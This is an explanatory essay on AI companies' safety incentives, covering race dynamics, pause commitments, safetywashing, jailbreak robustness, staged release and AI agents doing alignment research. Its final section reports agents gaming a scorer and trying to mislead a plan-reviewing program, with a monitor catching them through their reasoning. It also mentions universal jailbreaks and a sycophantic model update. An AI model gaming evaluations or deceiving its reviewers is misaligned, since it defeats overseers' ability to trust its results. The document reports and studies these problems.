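This explanation is also limited because it assumes that companies seek only profit. Askell and colleagues make that assumption to examine a bad case, and say they don't find it plausible. Staff and managers often care about people outside the company. Such concern may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, though the company also had a reputation to protect.

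### When a rival will launch anyway

With the same figures, a sincere company that counts all of H as if it were its own loss would wait, unless it expected a rival to launch a similar model with the same flaw. Attackers could then use the rival's model, so waiting would prevent only part of the harm, say 10%. Customers would also switch to the rival, which raises the assumed cost of the delay in the table from $20 million to $60 million.

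| | The rival also waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm that waiting prevents | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of waiting | $20 million | $60 million |
| Net result of waiting | $80 million better | $50 million worse |

On these numbers, a sincere company should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 38% likely to wait too. If two sincere companies each put the chance at 30%, both will launch. Each will then have evidence that it was right about the other, although both would have preferred to wait together.

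Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why it no longer promises to pause AI development alone. It acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

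Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research. It will wait for a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can contain catastrophic risk, it will delay when necessary to match their protections. Those conditions require much more certainty than the 38% in the example. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but its managers would make that choice at the time.

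Critics and defenders of the change disagree about what such promises are for. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the abandoned commitments as a matter of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made them, argued for the change because he considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In the launch example, a firm promise is useful because it makes the rival think the company is more likely to wait. A goal reassures the rival less, since the company can miss it without breaking its word.

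In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't running AI companies, so the experiment is better evidence that competition can encourage unsafe development than of how large that effect is at OpenAI or Google.

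The theory also assumes a single race that is well worth winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which companies cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which encourages their rivals to do the same. But real companies release one model after another, and being first may not be worth much. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants often do better than the first. They think drug companies, which also benefit from reaching the market early, avoid a similar race because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive.

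Imitation can also make companies safer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that after Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, 11 other companies adopted similar ones.

The argument about rivals works only if the rival's product has the same flaw. A criminal who can't get help from one model may get it from another, but a competitor's launch wouldn't have made ChatGPT flatter its users, so the argument couldn't have justified OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update. Fable 5's withdrawal also suggests that waiting can hurt companies less than they fear.

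### Defences that have to hold everywhere

A safety team has to close every weakness in a product, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a product has 50 weaknesses and the team has a 98% chance of closing each one before launch. The chance that it closes all 50 is 36%. If a more capable model brings another 50 weaknesses, the chance of closing them all drops to 13%, even though the team is as good as before.

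Capabilities may also improve faster than defences because capabilities are easier to measure. A developer can quickly check whether a model solved a programming task, but some harmful behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing one fix can take many long runs. Anthropic expects to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons strong enough, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

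This explains why the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. But Grok 4.5 was much easier to break than Claude Fable 5, probably because of how much work each company had put into its safeguards.

### Safetywashing

Companies would have a stronger reason to build good safeguards if buyers could recognise them. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers can't judge. Customers won't pay more for better safeguards if they can't tell which model has them. A company can therefore earn a reputation for safety from its papers and policies without improving its product.

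*Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, named this problem after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they help the environment. Its example is the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. A commenter recalled people working on AI ethics often using the term in 2018.

*Beware safety washing* defines safety washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when that isn't true. One tactic it lists is starting or expanding a safety team and publicizing it, but giving it little power. A company that did this would look good in any comparison of headcounts. The post also warns that a company has less reason to do safety work if it can get the credit without doing it.

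Test scores can mislead in a similar way. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined chatbots' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with it. MT-Bench, a common alignment benchmark, had a 79% correlation with the capability score, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a better score on MT-Bench and advertise this as progress on safety.

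A more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes, so a claim that it is safer isn't always false. But a better safety score doesn't show that anyone worked on safety. This is less of a problem when measuring resistance to attack, because the UK AI Security Institute found that such resistance depends little on capability.

Companies' own descriptions of safety also make it hard to hold them to account. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 public documents from three AI companies and found that the documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. Because the study interprets language, it can't show whether a company with vague documents has poor filters.

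Google DeepMind's overall safety grade didn't reflect how easy Gemini 3.1 Pro was to jailbreak. A company can sincerely value its safety research and still neglect its product's safeguards, so this mismatch doesn't prove that Google misled anyone. Reputation can still be informative, since Anthropic had the best grade and its model also held up against jailbreaking.

### What gradual release can find

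AI companies often argue that they learn how to make a model safe by releasing it in stages. There's a good case for this. Strauss and colleagues, who are critical of the companies, explain that a model's behaviour varies with the prompt, the software around it and repeated use over time. Laboratory tests often omit these factors.

Rare faults are also hard to find by testing with a small group. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a test with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing it. The same fault would affect about 100 of the first million customers. A company that watches for these cases can fix the fault before it releases the model to everyone else. It may therefore be acceptable to launch with some weak safeguards if that leads to stronger ones later.

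But those 100 people have taken part in a safety test, probably without realising it. De and colleagues criticise companies for making this kind of experimentation seem normal. Gradual release also works only if the company starts small, looks for the right problems and is willing to withdraw the model. OpenAI released its flattering update to all of ChatGPT's users within two days, so it learned of the fault quickly but exposed far more people to it than necessary.

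Gradual release works less well against deliberate misuse, because a single attacker among the first users may be enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected users, which suited that danger better than ordinary gradual release because it limited who could use the model as well as how many.

### Work and failures that outsiders can't see

A count of dedicated safety staff leaves out the safety work that other engineers do, a point Musk made in defending xAI. Strauss and colleagues cite evidence that companies have moved research teams closer to product teams. This could help researchers get their work into products, though Strauss and colleagues see it as a sign of commercial pressure.

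Failures are also difficult to count. Suppose one company has 10 serious incidents, detects 8 and publishes them all. Another has 40, detects 4 and publishes those. The second company appears twice as safe, although it had four times as many incidents. Anthropic's detailed reports on misuse may harm its reputation in this way. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) suggests that even talking about AI's safety problem can be bad for the company.

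Safety grades can instead favour companies that disclose more. The Future of Life Institute awards points for sharing information, and it acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing a company that discloses little from one that does little about safety. Anthropic's openness may therefore raise its grade in the institute's index more than it should, while making the company look worse than it should in a list of incidents. Attacks by outside testers allow a fairer comparison because the results don't depend on what a company chooses to publish.

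### AI that does safety work

Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI now does some of the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers limits progress on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. They built agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on one open problem, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training.

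*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the idea to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. A separate program scored the results, and the agents used the scores to improve their next attempt. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

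Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents' best methods for reducing alignment failures closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to suggest methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

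The comparison gave the agents an advantage. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human ideas, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, about as much as six and a half hours of one researcher's time. A company with 20 safety researchers and plenty of computing power might therefore get more of this work done than one with 100 researchers and very little computing power.

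The agents could also improve a model more capable than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That result covers only the ten behaviours in the study, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

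People still had to choose what to measure, and the agents can't improve a behaviour that nobody has found a way to score. *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses how hard it can be to evaluate automated research, especially if the agents might be hiding their real aims. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents reran an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but future models might not.

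The study also covered training, which is only part of product safety engineering. The agents didn't investigate criminals, answer abuse reports or decide whether to delay a launch. They could have helped OpenAI reduce the flattery in its GPT-4o update, but only if someone had added a test for it and held the release until the model passed. A useful staffing figure would now include the computing power and agent-hours a company uses for its safeguards, along with the number of people who check the results and can act on them.
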